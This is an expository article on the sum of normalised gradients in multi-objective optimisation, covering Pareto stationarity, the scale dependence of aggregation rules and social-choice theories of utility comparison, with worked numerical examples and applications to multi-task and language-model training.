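# Summing normalised gradients of several objectives: Pareto stationarity and fairness across different scales

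## Combining the gradients of several objectives

Multi-objective optimisation is the search for one set of parameters that keeps several quantities small at once. Each quantity is a function of the parameters and is called an objective, a cost or a loss. Past some point, lowering one objective usually raises another, and a method that adjusts the parameters step by step needs a rule for combining the changes that would lower each objective. One of the simplest rules is to sum the normalised gradients, which means rescaling each objective's gradient to length one, adding the results and moving the parameters in the direction opposite to the total. Economists have proposed this rule for choosing policies that a whole population shares, and machine-learning researchers use similar rules to train one network on several tasks.

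### Gradients and shared parameters

Write $x$ for the vector of parameters and $f$ for an objective. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists the rates at which $f$ changes as each parameter increases on its own. Drawn as an arrow, it points the way $f$ rises fastest, and its length is the rate of rise in that direction. A gradient step goes the other way,

$$x^{+} = x - \eta\,\nabla f(x),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number, the step size.

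This works because of a linear approximation. If the parameters move from $x$ to $x - \eta d$, for any update direction $d$, then $f$ changes by $-\eta\,\nabla f(x)\cdot d$ to first order, meaning that the error shrinks faster than the step does. The dot denotes the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For a small enough step, $f$ falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative.

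When several objectives share $x$, each has its own gradient $g_i = \nabla f_i(x)$, and an aggregation rule has to produce a single $d$ from all of them. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, consider one network with several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. The rule is needed only for the parameters that tasks share, because each of the others serves a single task. A survey by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, adds federated learning, where many clients train a common model and each client's performance is an objective. It also covers the alignment of language models, with helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as separate objectives.

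The parameters need not belong to a network. In *Aggregating Local Preferences to Guide Marginal Policy Adjustments* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2013), $x$ is a list of policy levels, such as a tax on spirits and the budget for national parks, and groups in the population disagree about how to adjust them. An "agent" is whoever or whatever holds an objective, such as a person, group, client or task. Economists usually give each agent a utility to maximise, so the objective to minimise is its negative.

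Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, meaning the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. Stepping against either one then raises the other objective. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, but they do not regard conflict as harmful in itself, since averaging the gradients is still the right way to descend the average objective. They argue that conflict becomes harmful when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is strong. The linear approximation then overestimates the improvement on the task with the longer gradient and underestimates the harm to the other.

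### Where no step helps every objective

Suppose one setting of the parameters does better on the first task and another does better on the second. Sener and Koltun point out that we can't rank the two without saying how much each task matters. We can still compare some points by dominance, where one point dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A point is Pareto optimal if no other point dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal if no other point is better on every objective at once. There are usually many Pareto optimal points. For example, *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) considers a single number $x$ and two agents with costs $x^2$ and $(x-1)^2$. Every $x$ from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal.

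Checking Pareto optimality means comparing a point with all others, which is hopeless for a large network. Gradients give a local test instead. A common descent direction is an update $d$ with $g_i \cdot d > 0$ for every $i$, so that a small step improves every objective. A point is Pareto stationary if no such direction exists, and this is equivalent to

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i = 0 \quad\text{for some weights } \lambda_i \ge 0 \text{ with } \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

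The set of all weighted averages of the gradients is their convex hull, and the condition is that zero lies in it. For two gradients, the hull is the line segment joining them. Zero lies on that segment only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. Two gradients can therefore conflict strongly and still allow a step that improves both objectives.

For the first half of the equivalence, suppose a weighted average of the gradients is zero. Its inner product with any $d$ is then zero. If $d$ improved every objective, its inner products with the gradients would all be strictly positive, and their weighted average could not be zero. Hence no $d$ improves every objective. For the other half, suppose the convex hull of the gradients does not contain zero, and let $v$ be the point of the hull closest to zero. Lei, Gong and Yang (2025), in *A two-stage search algorithm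 for constrained multi-gradient descent*, show that the inner product of $v$ with every gradient is at least the squared length of $v$, which makes $v$ a common descent direction. Sampaio (2025), in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*, proves both halves at once with Gordan's theorem, a classical result on systems of linear inequalities.

The length of that shortest vector measures how far a point is from being Pareto stationary:

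$$\gamma(x) = \min_{\lambda}\ \Big\lVert \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i \Big\rVert ,$$

with the same restrictions on the weights. With a single objective, $\gamma$ is just the length of the gradient. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, state their convergence results in terms of it, and Sampaio uses the same quantity under the name "Pareto stationarity gap".

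Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, since a common descent direction would lead to a better point. However, a Pareto stationary point may not be Pareto optimal. An objective's gradient is zero at a local maximum, so such a point is Pareto stationary even though it is the worst point nearby for that objective. A convex objective is one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, which rules out such maxima. When all the objectives are convex, every Pareto stationary point is weakly Pareto optimal.

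For convex objectives, a Pareto stationary point is weakly Pareto optimal but may not be Pareto optimal. Let the objectives be $x^2$ and $y^2$, and consider the point $(0, 1)$. The first gradient is zero there, so putting all the weight on it satisfies the stationarity condition, yet moving to $(0, 0)$ improves the second objective without worsening the first. If the objectives are strictly convex, every Pareto stationary point is Pareto optimal, as a lemma in *Convergence rates analysis of a multiobjective proximal gradient method* (2020) states. For convex objectives, it is also enough that every weight $\lambda_i$ be positive. Neural network losses are not convex, so a Pareto stationary point reached in training may be a poor solution even though first-order methods can find no direction that improves every objective.

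Papers use different names for this condition. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), which concerns language models, calls it "Pareto critical". Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, call it "weakly Pareto stationary". Lei and colleagues do too, and they reserve "Pareto stationary" for the stricter condition that no direction improves one objective without worsening another, to first order. The point $(0, 1)$ above fails this stricter condition. "Pareto stationary" more commonly refers to the looser condition, that zero lies in the convex hull of the gradients.

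### The plain sum

Now take two objectives whose gradients at the current point are

$$g_1 = (10,\ 0), \qquad g_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8).$$

The two gradients have lengths 10 and 1 and an inner product of $-6$, so they conflict, at an angle of about 127 degrees. Common descent directions still exist because the gradients are not exactly opposite, and $\gamma$ is about 0.75.

Adding the gradients gives $(9.4,\ 0.8)$, which lies within five degrees of $g_1$. The sum's inner product is 94 with $g_1$ and $-5.64 + 0.64 = -5$ with $g_2$. A step against the sum therefore improves objective 1 and worsens objective 2, even though a different step would improve both.

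Converting an error from millimetres to centimetres multiplies it by one tenth. If objective 1 is rescaled this way, the parameters stay the same, and so does the way objective 1 ranks any two settings of them. But its gradient becomes $(1, 0)$, the sum becomes $(0.4,\ 0.8)$, and the inner product with $g_2$ becomes $+0.4$, so the same procedure now improves both objectives. If the factor is one twentieth, the procedure worsens objective 1 instead of objective 2.

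| Objective 1 multiplied by | Its gradient | Plain sum $s$ | $s \cdot (10, 0)$ | $s \cdot g_2$ | Effect of a small step against $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (9.4, 0.8) | 94 | −5 | improves 1, worsens 2 |
| 1/10 | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.8) | 4 | 0.4 | improves both |
| 1/20 | (0.5, 0) | (−0.1, 0.8) | −1 | 0.7 | worsens 1, improves 2 |

Only factors between 0.06 and about 0.167 give a step that improves both objectives. Pareto stationarity does not depend on the factor, because if some weights make the weighted sum of the gradients zero, other weights do so after rescaling. The size of $\gamma$ does depend on the factor, and falls from 0.75 to 0.45 when the factor is one tenth. A reported $\gamma$ of 0.1 therefore partly reflects the choice of units, whereas a value of zero depends only on the problem.

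Multiplying an objective by a factor is the same as giving it that weight in the sum, so adding up losses in their original units implicitly chooses weights. Choosing them deliberately gives the weighted-sum method, which minimises one fixed linear combination of the objectives. According to Sener and Koltun, finding weights that work typically takes either a computationally demanding search over scalings or a heuristic. Chen and colleagues note that, whatever the weights, a weighted sum can reach only the convex parts of the Pareto front, the curve formed by the objective values of all Pareto optimal points.

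Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured how much gradient lengths differ between tasks when small language models (3 and 7 billion parameters) are trained by reinforcement learning, which updates a model using rewards for good answers. They sampled the tasks equally often, so dataset size could not explain the differences. In a mix of four tasks, the squared gradient length for writing code was up to 15 times that for mathematics problems. In a mix of three mathematical datasets, the squared length for plain arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others. Taking the square root, and because all tasks shared one step size, the model in effect learned arithmetic with a step up to 5.7 times as large.

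Arithmetic had long gradients but improved the least of the three datasets in the second half of training, so long gradients were not a useful sign of which tasks had the most left to learn. Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks with longer gradients more often. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points, and rose in the sixth. Some of these differences are too small to be strong evidence, and Wu and colleagues claim only that gradient length is an unreliable guide across tasks.

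Part of the imbalance can come from how tasks are scored. *GoLongRL* (2026), on training language models with long inputs, derives that a task's gradient grows with the variance of its reward across answers to the same prompt, so a change of metric can lengthen or shorten the gradient. The paper also concludes that tasks with graded scores will dominate tasks with right-or-wrong scores. This does not hold in general, because right-or-wrong scoring has the largest possible variance among rewards between 0 and 1 with a given average.

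### Giving every gradient length one

The rule under study removes length from the calculation:

$$x^{+} = x - \eta \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert},$$

where an objective whose gradient is zero contributes nothing. In the example it adds $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$ to get $(0.4,\ 0.8)$, and it does so whatever positive factor multiplies objective 1. It agrees with the middle row of the table because one tenth happens to be the factor that brings $g_1$ to length one.

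Some papers describe variants of this rule in other terms. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) studies a model that both interprets and produces images, and identifies unequal gradient lengths as the way its two objectives interfere. One remedy it tests weights each objective by the other's gradient length, divided by the sum of the two lengths. The weighted sum equals the sum of the two normalised gradients times a common factor, so it has exactly the direction of the rule above, at least at the steps where the weights have just been updated. Benjamin and colleagues multiply each group's normalised gradient by the group's share of the population. Their gradients come from surveys, and they normalise each one "since its magnitude has no meaning".

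A point where the normalised gradients sum to zero is Pareto stationary, but Pareto stationary points can treat the agents very differently. Gupta and colleagues criticise the rule for this, using their example of two agents on a line. Strictly between 0 and 1, the normalised gradients are $+1$ and $-1$, so they cancel and the rule stays wherever it starts. This happens even at 0.99, where one agent has nearly everything it could want and the other has almost nothing.

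Discarding the lengths of the gradients raises a separate difficulty. Suppose $g_1$ and $g_2$ belong to two people, and $g_1$ is ten times as long. If this is only because someone recorded the first person's costs in smaller units, discarding the length corrects an accident of measurement. If the first person really does stand to gain or lose ten times as much from the same change, the rule gives both people the same influence despite their unequal stakes, and two people with little at stake can outweigh one with more to lose. The rule uses only the directions of the gradients, so it produces the same update in both cases, and someone has to decide separately which case applies.

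## Deciding whether an objective's scale carries information

Economists and philosophers study what an objective's scale means under the name "comparability of utilities". They ask which comparisons between people's utilities are meaningful and which come only from the numbers chosen to represent those utilities.

### What a scale can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* pairs each answer with a set of changes to the numbers that preserve their information. A rule that respects the answer must give the same result before and after any of those changes. Three of the answers matter here.

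| What is meaningful | Changes that a rule must ignore | Effect on agent $i$'s gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ordering of outcomes | $f_i \to \varphi_i(f_i)$, for any increasing $\varphi_i$ | Length changes by a factor that varies from point to point |
| Differences within one agent | $f_i \to a_i f_i + b_i$, with $a_i > 0$ | Length changes by the same factor $a_i$ everywhere |
| Differences between agents too | $f_i \to a f_i + b_i$, with one $a > 0$ for everyone | All agents' gradients change by the same factor |

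If only the ordering of an objective's values matters, the length of its gradient carries no information. Replacing a loss $f$ with $\varphi(f)$, such as its square or logarithm, multiplies the gradient by $\varphi'(f)$. If $\varphi$ is smooth with a positive slope, this can lengthen the gradient at one point and shorten it at another but keeps its direction, so the sum of normalised gradients stays the same.

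If differences in one agent's objective are meaningful, normalising its gradient discards more information than necessary. A small step along the gradient where its length is 10 gains the agent ten times as much as an equal step where its length is 1, whatever the units. If differences are also comparable between agents, a gradient ten times as long as another agent's means that ten times as much is at stake. The rule's result then only has to stay the same when every objective is multiplied by the same positive factor. The plain sum of the gradients already meets this requirement, because such a factor doesn't change its direction.

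Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, observes that we compare different people's gains in utility all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He accepts that we often get this wrong, especially with people from a very different background, but he doesn't think these errors make the comparisons meaningless. He also points out that to add utilities we only need to compare differences in utility, so we don't need to know who is better off overall. This fits the fact that adding a constant to an objective doesn't change its gradient.

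If utilities can't be compared between agents, no rule can rank three or more alternatives consistently for every possible set of preferences while respecting unanimity, avoiding a dictator and comparing any two alternatives using only the agents' utilities for those two. Kenneth Arrow proved this for ordinal utilities, and Amartya Sen extended it to utilities whose differences can be compared within one agent. The sum of normalised gradients doesn't contradict this result, because it produces a direction to move in rather than a ranking. Methods that put utilities on a common scale do produce a ranking, so they have to give up one of the conditions. Usually they let other alternatives affect the comparison of two, which leads to several of the objections below.

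### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

Most branches of economic theory use only the ordering of outcomes, as Harsanyi notes, but the theory of risk taking uses a utility that belongs to the middle row of the table. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few consistency conditions, then the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some function $u$ of the outcomes. To construct $u$, take the worst outcome $W$ and the best outcome $B$. For any other outcome $M$, find the probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between getting $M$ for certain and a lottery that gives $B$ with probability $p$ and $W$ otherwise. If $p = 0.7$, any valid utility must satisfy

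$$u(M) = 0.7\,u(B) + 0.3\,u(W).$$

The preferences determine the 0.7, but all they determine about $u(B)$ and $u(W)$ is that $u(B)$ is larger. Setting them to 1 and 0 gives $u(M) = 0.7$, and setting them to 120 and 20 gives $u(M) = 90$. The second version is 100 times the first plus 20, and it ranks every lottery the same way. This is why a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique only up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Differences in one person's utility can still be compared through that person's choices. Harsanyi shows that going from $A$ to $A'$ is a bigger gain than going from $C$ to $C'$ exactly when the person prefers an even chance of $A'$ or $C$ to an even chance of $C'$ or $A$.

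Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 concerns a group whose members all have preferences of this kind, and which has such preferences itself. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then its utility is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant:

$$u_{\text{group}} = c_0 + \sum_i c_i\, u_i .$$

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short proof for a finite number of outcomes. Each utility is written as a vector with one entry per outcome. If the group's vector were not a combination of the members' vectors and the vector of ones, part of it would be orthogonal to all of them. Shifting the probabilities of a uniform lottery slightly along that part would keep their sum at one and leave every member's expected utility unchanged, but it would change the group's. This would contradict the assumption that the group is indifferent between two lotteries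 whenever every member is.

The proof shows that weights exist but doesn't determine them. According to *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017), the weights can be negative unless we also assume that the group prefers whatever benefits one member and harms none. With that assumption they must be positive, but the group may still give very little weight to someone with "bad taste", or extra weight to someone whose preferences are unusual. The weights also depend on the units, since multiplying $u_1$ by ten and dividing $c_1$ by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Anyone who wants to add utilities, or losses, therefore needs some other way to choose a scale.

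### Shared units

The most direct way is to convert every objective to a common unit before taking gradients, and to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, f_i(x),$$

where $p_i$ is the value of one unit of objective $i$, for example in dollars. If an hour of delay costs 30 dollars and a kilowatt-hour of electricity costs 20 cents, then saving ten minutes is worth 25 kilowatt-hours.

When the costs fall on different people, a dollar may not matter equally to each. Suppose a policy costs someone with an income of $100,000 the equivalent of $100 and gives someone with an income of $10,000 a benefit worth $20. In dollars, the policy does more harm than good. But if utility is logarithmic in income, a dollar matters ten times as much to the second person, so their gain is twice the first person's loss. Money measures also have formal problems. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag,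 2024) notes that consumer surplus, the usual money measure of consumers' welfare, is sensitive to how the alternatives are labelled.

A designer may also have chosen the objectives' relative sizes deliberately, in which case they carry information. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) trains robots on several reward components. It divides all of them by the standard deviation of their total, because rescaling each one to unit variance would erase the ratios between them. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which also trains with several rewards, likewise keeps the prescribed weights and changes only the common divisor.

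### Equal range

Relative utilitarianism gives every agent the same distance between best and worst. For costs, this means minimising

$$\sum_i \frac{f_i(x) - \min f_i}{\max f_i - \min f_i},$$

where the minimum and maximum are over some set of options. Börgers and Choo derive the rule from three main conditions, alongside respect for unanimous preferences. The trade-off between two people must depend only on those two people's preferences. It must not change when people revise their views of redundant options, meaning those that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others. And the rule must treat everyone alike.

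The result depends heavily on which options set the range, as Peitler and Schlag illustrate with an example from Pearce. Under option $x$, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option $y$, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. With only two options in the range, each child's preference counts as exactly 1, so equal range is a majority vote and $x$ wins by four to one. If the range also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, 1,000 toys might be worth 0.999 on a scale from death at 0 to 1,001 toys at 1. Then $x$ scores 4 and $y$ scores 4.996, so $y$ wins.

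Including every conceivable outcome makes the answer depend on options that nobody would choose, although it seems to fix the problem. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection to Arrow in 1951. Suppose there are two agents and ten options. Agent 1's cost is 0 for five options and 10 for the others. Agent 2's cost is 100 for one option, 0 for another and 50 for the remaining eight. The choice is between option A, with costs of 0 and 100, and option B, with costs of 10 and 50. Equal range gives A a total of $0 + 1 = 1$ and B a total of $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, so A wins. Now suppose we add an eleventh option with costs of 40 and 100, which is worse than A for agent 1 and no better for agent 2. Agent 1's range becomes 40, and B's total falls to $0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75$. A's total is still 1, so B wins.

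If people report their own utilities, equal range also rewards exaggeration. Suppose someone values three outcomes at 1, 0.6 and 0, and everyone else's scores for them add up to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.6. With an honest report, the second outcome beats the first by 2.1 to 2.0. If the person reports 0 instead of 0.6, the first outcome wins by 2.0 to 1.5. If everyone pushes their scores to 0 or 1, the method becomes approval voting, in which people only mark which options they accept, and all information about intensity is lost. The same problem can arise with training losses if the clients or voters who supply them can misreport them.

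Equal range also raises a question of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that it treats someone who is content with cheap food and someone who is satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets their favourite. Sen pointed out another symmetrical choice, which is to set the worst option to 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) describes a similar "unit-sum" convention as standard in some research on dividing items among agents.

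### Equal variance

Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range takes all the options into account:

$$\sum_i \frac{f_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of $f_i$ over the options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend this choice. They are mainly interested in someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they intend their arguments to apply to people's utilities too.

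The aim is to give each theory an "equal say". A theory that rates all options the same has no influence, so a theory's influence is measured by its distance from such a theory. Ordinary Euclidean distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so using it leads to equal variance. Using the largest deviation on any one option instead leads to equal range, so this argument alone doesn't determine which normalisation to use. A second argument, based on how much a theory expects to gain from a little extra weight, also supports equal variance.

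They object that equal range gives too much influence to theories that sort options into two groups. In their example, a woman gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a utilitarianism whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony. Equal range makes one lie as bad as that worst case, so she must not lie to a murderer even to save her family. In the ten-option example, agent 1 sorts the options into two groups, and equal variance reduces its influence enough to change the choice from A to B.

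However, a standard deviation depends on how likely each option is. Suppose A and the option with a cost of 10 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2 each have probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the other eight options split the remaining 0.6 equally. Agent 2's standard deviation rises from 22.4 to 31.6, agent 1's stays at 5, and the choice goes back to A.

| Scale | Divisors for agents 1 and 2 | Total for A | Total for B | Lower cost |
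|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, ten options | 10 and 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | A |
| Range, with the unwanted eleventh option | 40 and 100 | 1.00 | 0.75 | B |
| Standard deviation, equal probabilities | 5 and 22.4 | 4.47 | 4.24 | B |
| Standard deviation, two options likelier | 5 and 31.6 | 3.16 | 3.58 | A |

(The totals leave out the means, which add the same amount to both options.)

MacAskill and colleagues also consider whether to compute the statistics separately for each decision or once across all the decisions someone might face. Computing them separately is much easier, but it can produce cyclic choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It also rules out the possibility that a decision matters more to one party than to another. They prefer computing them once, but admit that we would rarely know enough to do so.

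The same choice comes up in reinforcement learning for language models, where a model generates a group of answers to each prompt and several rewards score them. *GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward within the group before summing. Suppose a group has two answers, and a style reward gives the correct one 0.49 and the incorrect one 0.50. After standardising, the style difference of 0.01 almost cancels the difference in correctness. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that if the style scores had been identical, the style reward would have contributed nothing. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from the model's answers before reinforcement learning, and freezes them. This keeps the trade-off between rewards fixed, but makes it depend on the answers the starting model produced.

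### Dividing by the initial loss

In machine learning the range of a loss is usually unknown, so some methods use the loss at the start of training instead. Milojković, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Gradient Descent for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, wanted to train a recommender on objectives such as relevance and revenue, and they replaced each gradient with

$$\frac{\nabla f_i(x)}{f_i(x_0)},$$

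where $x_0$ is the initial setting of the parameters. They treat the initial loss as an empirical maximum, so that the rescaled loss should almost always lie between 0 and 1. They call this gradient normalisation, but the rescaled gradients don't have length one.

Suppose the earlier gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ occur at the start of training, where the losses are 8 and 0.5. Dividing each gradient by its initial loss gives $(1.25, 0)$ and $(-1.2, 1.6)$, and a step against their sum, $(0.05, 1.6)$, improves both objectives. Adding 1.5 to the second loss everywhere changes neither original gradient but raises the second initial loss to 2. The sum of the rescaled gradients becomes $(0.95, 0.4)$, and a step against it makes the second objective worse.

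The method therefore assumes that each loss has a meaningful zero, whereas the zero of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is arbitrary. It works best when every loss can fall close to zero. A loss that starts at 2.3 and can't go below 2.0 can fall by at most 13%. The weights also depend on the starting model. If a pretrained model is already good at one task, that task has a small initial loss and so gets a large weight.

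### Fixed weights and weights that change at every point

All of these methods except standardising within each group of answers give every objective a constant weight once someone has chosen the units, the option set and the probabilities, or the starting point. Normalising gradients instead gives objective $i$ the weight $1/\lVert g_i(x) \rVert$, which changes with the parameters $x$.

If the two agents on a line from before instead have costs $x^2$ and $4(x-1)^2$, minimising the plain sum leads to $x = 0.8$, which favours the second agent. Between 0 and 1 the costs have ranges of 1 and 4, so equal-range scaling divides the second cost by 4 and leads to $x = 0.5$. Each agent's pull weakens as $x$ approaches that agent's optimum, and this determines where the process stops.

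Normalising the gradients removes that weakening, so the rule stays wherever it starts between the two optima. With the costs back at $x^2$ and $(x-1)^2$, the gradients at $x = 0.99$ are 1.98 and $-0.02$, so the rule gives the second agent 99 times the weight of the first. At 0.5 the weights are equal, and at 0.01 the ratio is reversed. If only each agent's ordering of outcomes is meaningful, these changing weights are hard to criticise, because the orderings give no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.99. If the sizes of the differences in each agent's own cost are also meaningful, a fixed weight uses information that normalising the gradients discards.

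### A test for the practitioner

One test before normalising is to ask whether anyone who relies on an objective would object if it were multiplied by ten. If they would only need to rescale their charts, the objective's scale relative to the others carries no information. If someone says the objective would then count for too much, the next question is how much of another objective one unit of this one is worth, and where that figure comes from. A good answer is a price, a contract or a reward size that the designer chose on purpose, rather than a software library's default setting.

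The next check is to apply the exchange rate to a case where the stakes are obvious, like the toys and the illness. If the toy counts as much as the cure, the scale isn't informative, even if everyone uses the same units. Long gradients aren't evidence that a scale is informative either, since in the experiments of Wu and colleagues the task with the longest gradients improved the least.

If the exchange rate is sound, it can serve as a fixed weight, provided any rescaling uses a factor common to all objectives. If no exchange rate is available but differences within each agent's scale are reliable, equalising ranges or variances is reasonable, as long as the option set and probabilities are written down before anyone sees which result they favour. If only the orderings are reliable, normalising the gradients loses no meaningful information. Someone may still want to normalise when scale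 is informative, for example to stop one person with extremely strong preferences from deciding everything. MacAskill and colleagues recognise this as a separate purpose. It needs a defence on grounds of fairness, because the differences in stakes are then real.

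## Computing the sum of normalised gradients and checking what it guarantees

If the lengths of the gradients should not count, the sum of normalised gradients takes only a few lines of code to compute. Its guarantees depend on the number of objectives. With two, a small enough step improves both until no step can improve both, but with three or more, a step can harm one objective even when a different step would improve them all.

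### The procedure

One update goes as follows.

1. Compute each objective's gradient $g_i$ at the current $x$, for the shared parameters only.
2. Compute its length $\ell_i = \lVert g_i \rVert$ over all the shared parameters together.
3. Set $u_i = g_i/\ell_i$ if $\ell_i > 0$, and $u_i = 0$ otherwise.
4. Add the results to get $s = \sum_i u_i$.
5. Move to $x^{+} = x - \eta s$.

Normalising each layer of a network separately in step 2 would change the direction of $g_i$, and the proofs below would no longer apply.

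For the earlier gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the sum of the normalised gradients is $s = (0.4, 0.8)$. With $\eta = 0.01$, objective 1 falls by about $0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$ and objective 2 by about $0.01 \times 0.4 = 0.004$.

The convention in step 3 avoids dividing by zero, but an objective's influence then drops abruptly to nothing when its gradient reaches zero, since even a gradient of length one millionth has as much influence as any other. A common way to smooth this drop is to divide by $\ell_i + \varepsilon$ for a small constant $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a gradient of length 10 is rescaled to length 0.999 and one of length 0.01 to length 0.5, so an objective loses influence gradually as its gradient vanishes. The drawback is that an objective's units again affect its influence when its gradient is not much longer than $\varepsilon$.

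### Why a resting point is Pareto stationary

Suppose that no gradient is zero and that $s = 0$. Then $\sum_i g_i/\ell_i = 0$, which is already a combination of the gradients with positive coefficients. The coefficients $1/\ell_i$ need not add up to one, so we divide each by their total:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1/\ell_i}{\sum_j 1/\ell_j}, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i = \frac{s}{\sum_j 1/\ell_j} = 0 .$$

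These weights are positive and sum to one, so the point is Pareto stationary. If some gradient is zero, the point is also Pareto stationary, because we can put all the weight on that objective.

The formula is also useful before the rule has converged. Its right-hand side is a weighted average of the gradients, so its length can't be smaller than $\gamma$, the length of the shortest such average. A program can therefore report $\lVert s \rVert / \sum_j (1/\ell_j)$ as an upper bound on $\gamma$ with almost no extra computation. In the example, the bound is $0.894/1.1 \approx 0.81$ and the true value is 0.75.

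If the objectives are convex, a resting point with no zero gradients minimises $\sum_i \lambda_i f_i$ for these weights, and it is Pareto optimal because the weights are all positive. The weights depend on where the rule stops rather than on anyone's choice, and the objective with the shortest gradient gets the largest weight. For the two agents on a line, the weights at $x = 0.99$ are 0.01 and 0.99, and $x = 0.99$ minimises $0.01\,x^2 + 0.99\,(x-1)^2$.

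### Two objectives

Let $\theta$ be the angle between two nonzero gradients, so that $u_1 \cdot u_2 = \cos\theta$. Then

$$u_1 \cdot s = u_1 \cdot u_1 + u_1 \cdot u_2 = 1 + \cos\theta,$$

and $u_2 \cdot s$ is the same. Relative to the length of its own gradient, each objective improves at the rate $1 + \cos\theta$. This is positive unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the example $\cos\theta = -0.6$, so both rates are 0.4. In original units, objective 1 improves ten times as fast as objective 2, because its gradient is ten times as long.

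These rates are only first-order, so we also need to know how small the step must be. Suppose the gradient of $f_i$ changes by at most $L_i$ per unit of distance. The usual quadratic bound on the error of the linear approximation gives

$$f_i(x - \eta s) \le f_i(x) - \eta\, \ell_i (1 + \cos\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2} L_i\, \eta^2 \lVert s \rVert^2 .$$

Since $\lVert s \rVert^2 = 2(1 + \cos\theta)$, the angle factors out, and $f_i$ falls whenever $\eta < \ell_i/L_i$. For a quadratic with equal curvature in every direction, $\ell_i/L_i$ is the distance to the minimum. The objective closest to its own optimum by this measure therefore limits the step, even when the two gradients barely conflict. A fixed step eventually becomes too long if the path approaches a minimum of either objective. This problem does not arise near a resting point where both gradients stay large, because $s$ shrinks to zero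 there.

With two objectives, the gradients point in opposite directions at every Pareto stationary point where neither is zero, so $u_1 + u_2 = 0$. The rule therefore stops at the first such point it reaches, and the outcome depends on where it starts.

For two agents whose costs are squared distances to their ideal points, we can work out exactly how. Let the ideal points be $a = (0, 0)$ and $b = (4, 0)$. The resting points are those strictly between $a$ and $b$. Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the gradients of the two distances, so in the limit of very small steps the difference between the distances changes at the rate

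$$-(u_1 - u_2) \cdot (u_1 + u_2) = -(1 - 1) = 0 .$$

An agent keeps whatever advantage in distance it has at the start. At the starting point $(0, 3)$, the distances are 3 and 5, so agent 1 is ahead by 2. The distances add up to 4 on the segment, so the rule stops at $(1, 0)$, where they are 1 and 3. From $(4, 3)$ it stops at $(3, 0)$, and from $(2, 3)$ at $(2, 0)$.

The endpoints behave differently because of the convention for zero gradients. At $a$, agent 1's gradient is zero, so only agent 2's gradient contributes to the sum. The rule takes one step of length $\eta$ towards $b$ and then stops at another Pareto optimal point, which is worse for agent 1.

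### Three or more objectives

With more objectives, the relative rate of improvement for objective $i$ is

$$u_i \cdot s = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \cos\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between gradients $i$ and $j$. The 1 is the objective's own contribution. A single other objective can at most cancel it, since no cosine is below $-1$, but two or more together can outweigh it.

Take the unit gradients

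$$u_1 = u_2 = (1,\ 0), \qquad u_3 = (-0.6,\ 0.8).$$

This example adds a second objective to the earlier pair, with the same normalised gradient as the first. The sum is $(1.4, 0.8)$, and its inner product with $u_3$ is $-0.84 + 0.64 = -0.2$, so a small step makes the third objective worse. A common descent direction still exists, since the earlier update $(0.4, 0.8)$ improves every objective at the rate 0.4. Normalisation prevents any objective from dominating because of its units, but the third objective still gets worse because the other two share a direction and together outweigh it.

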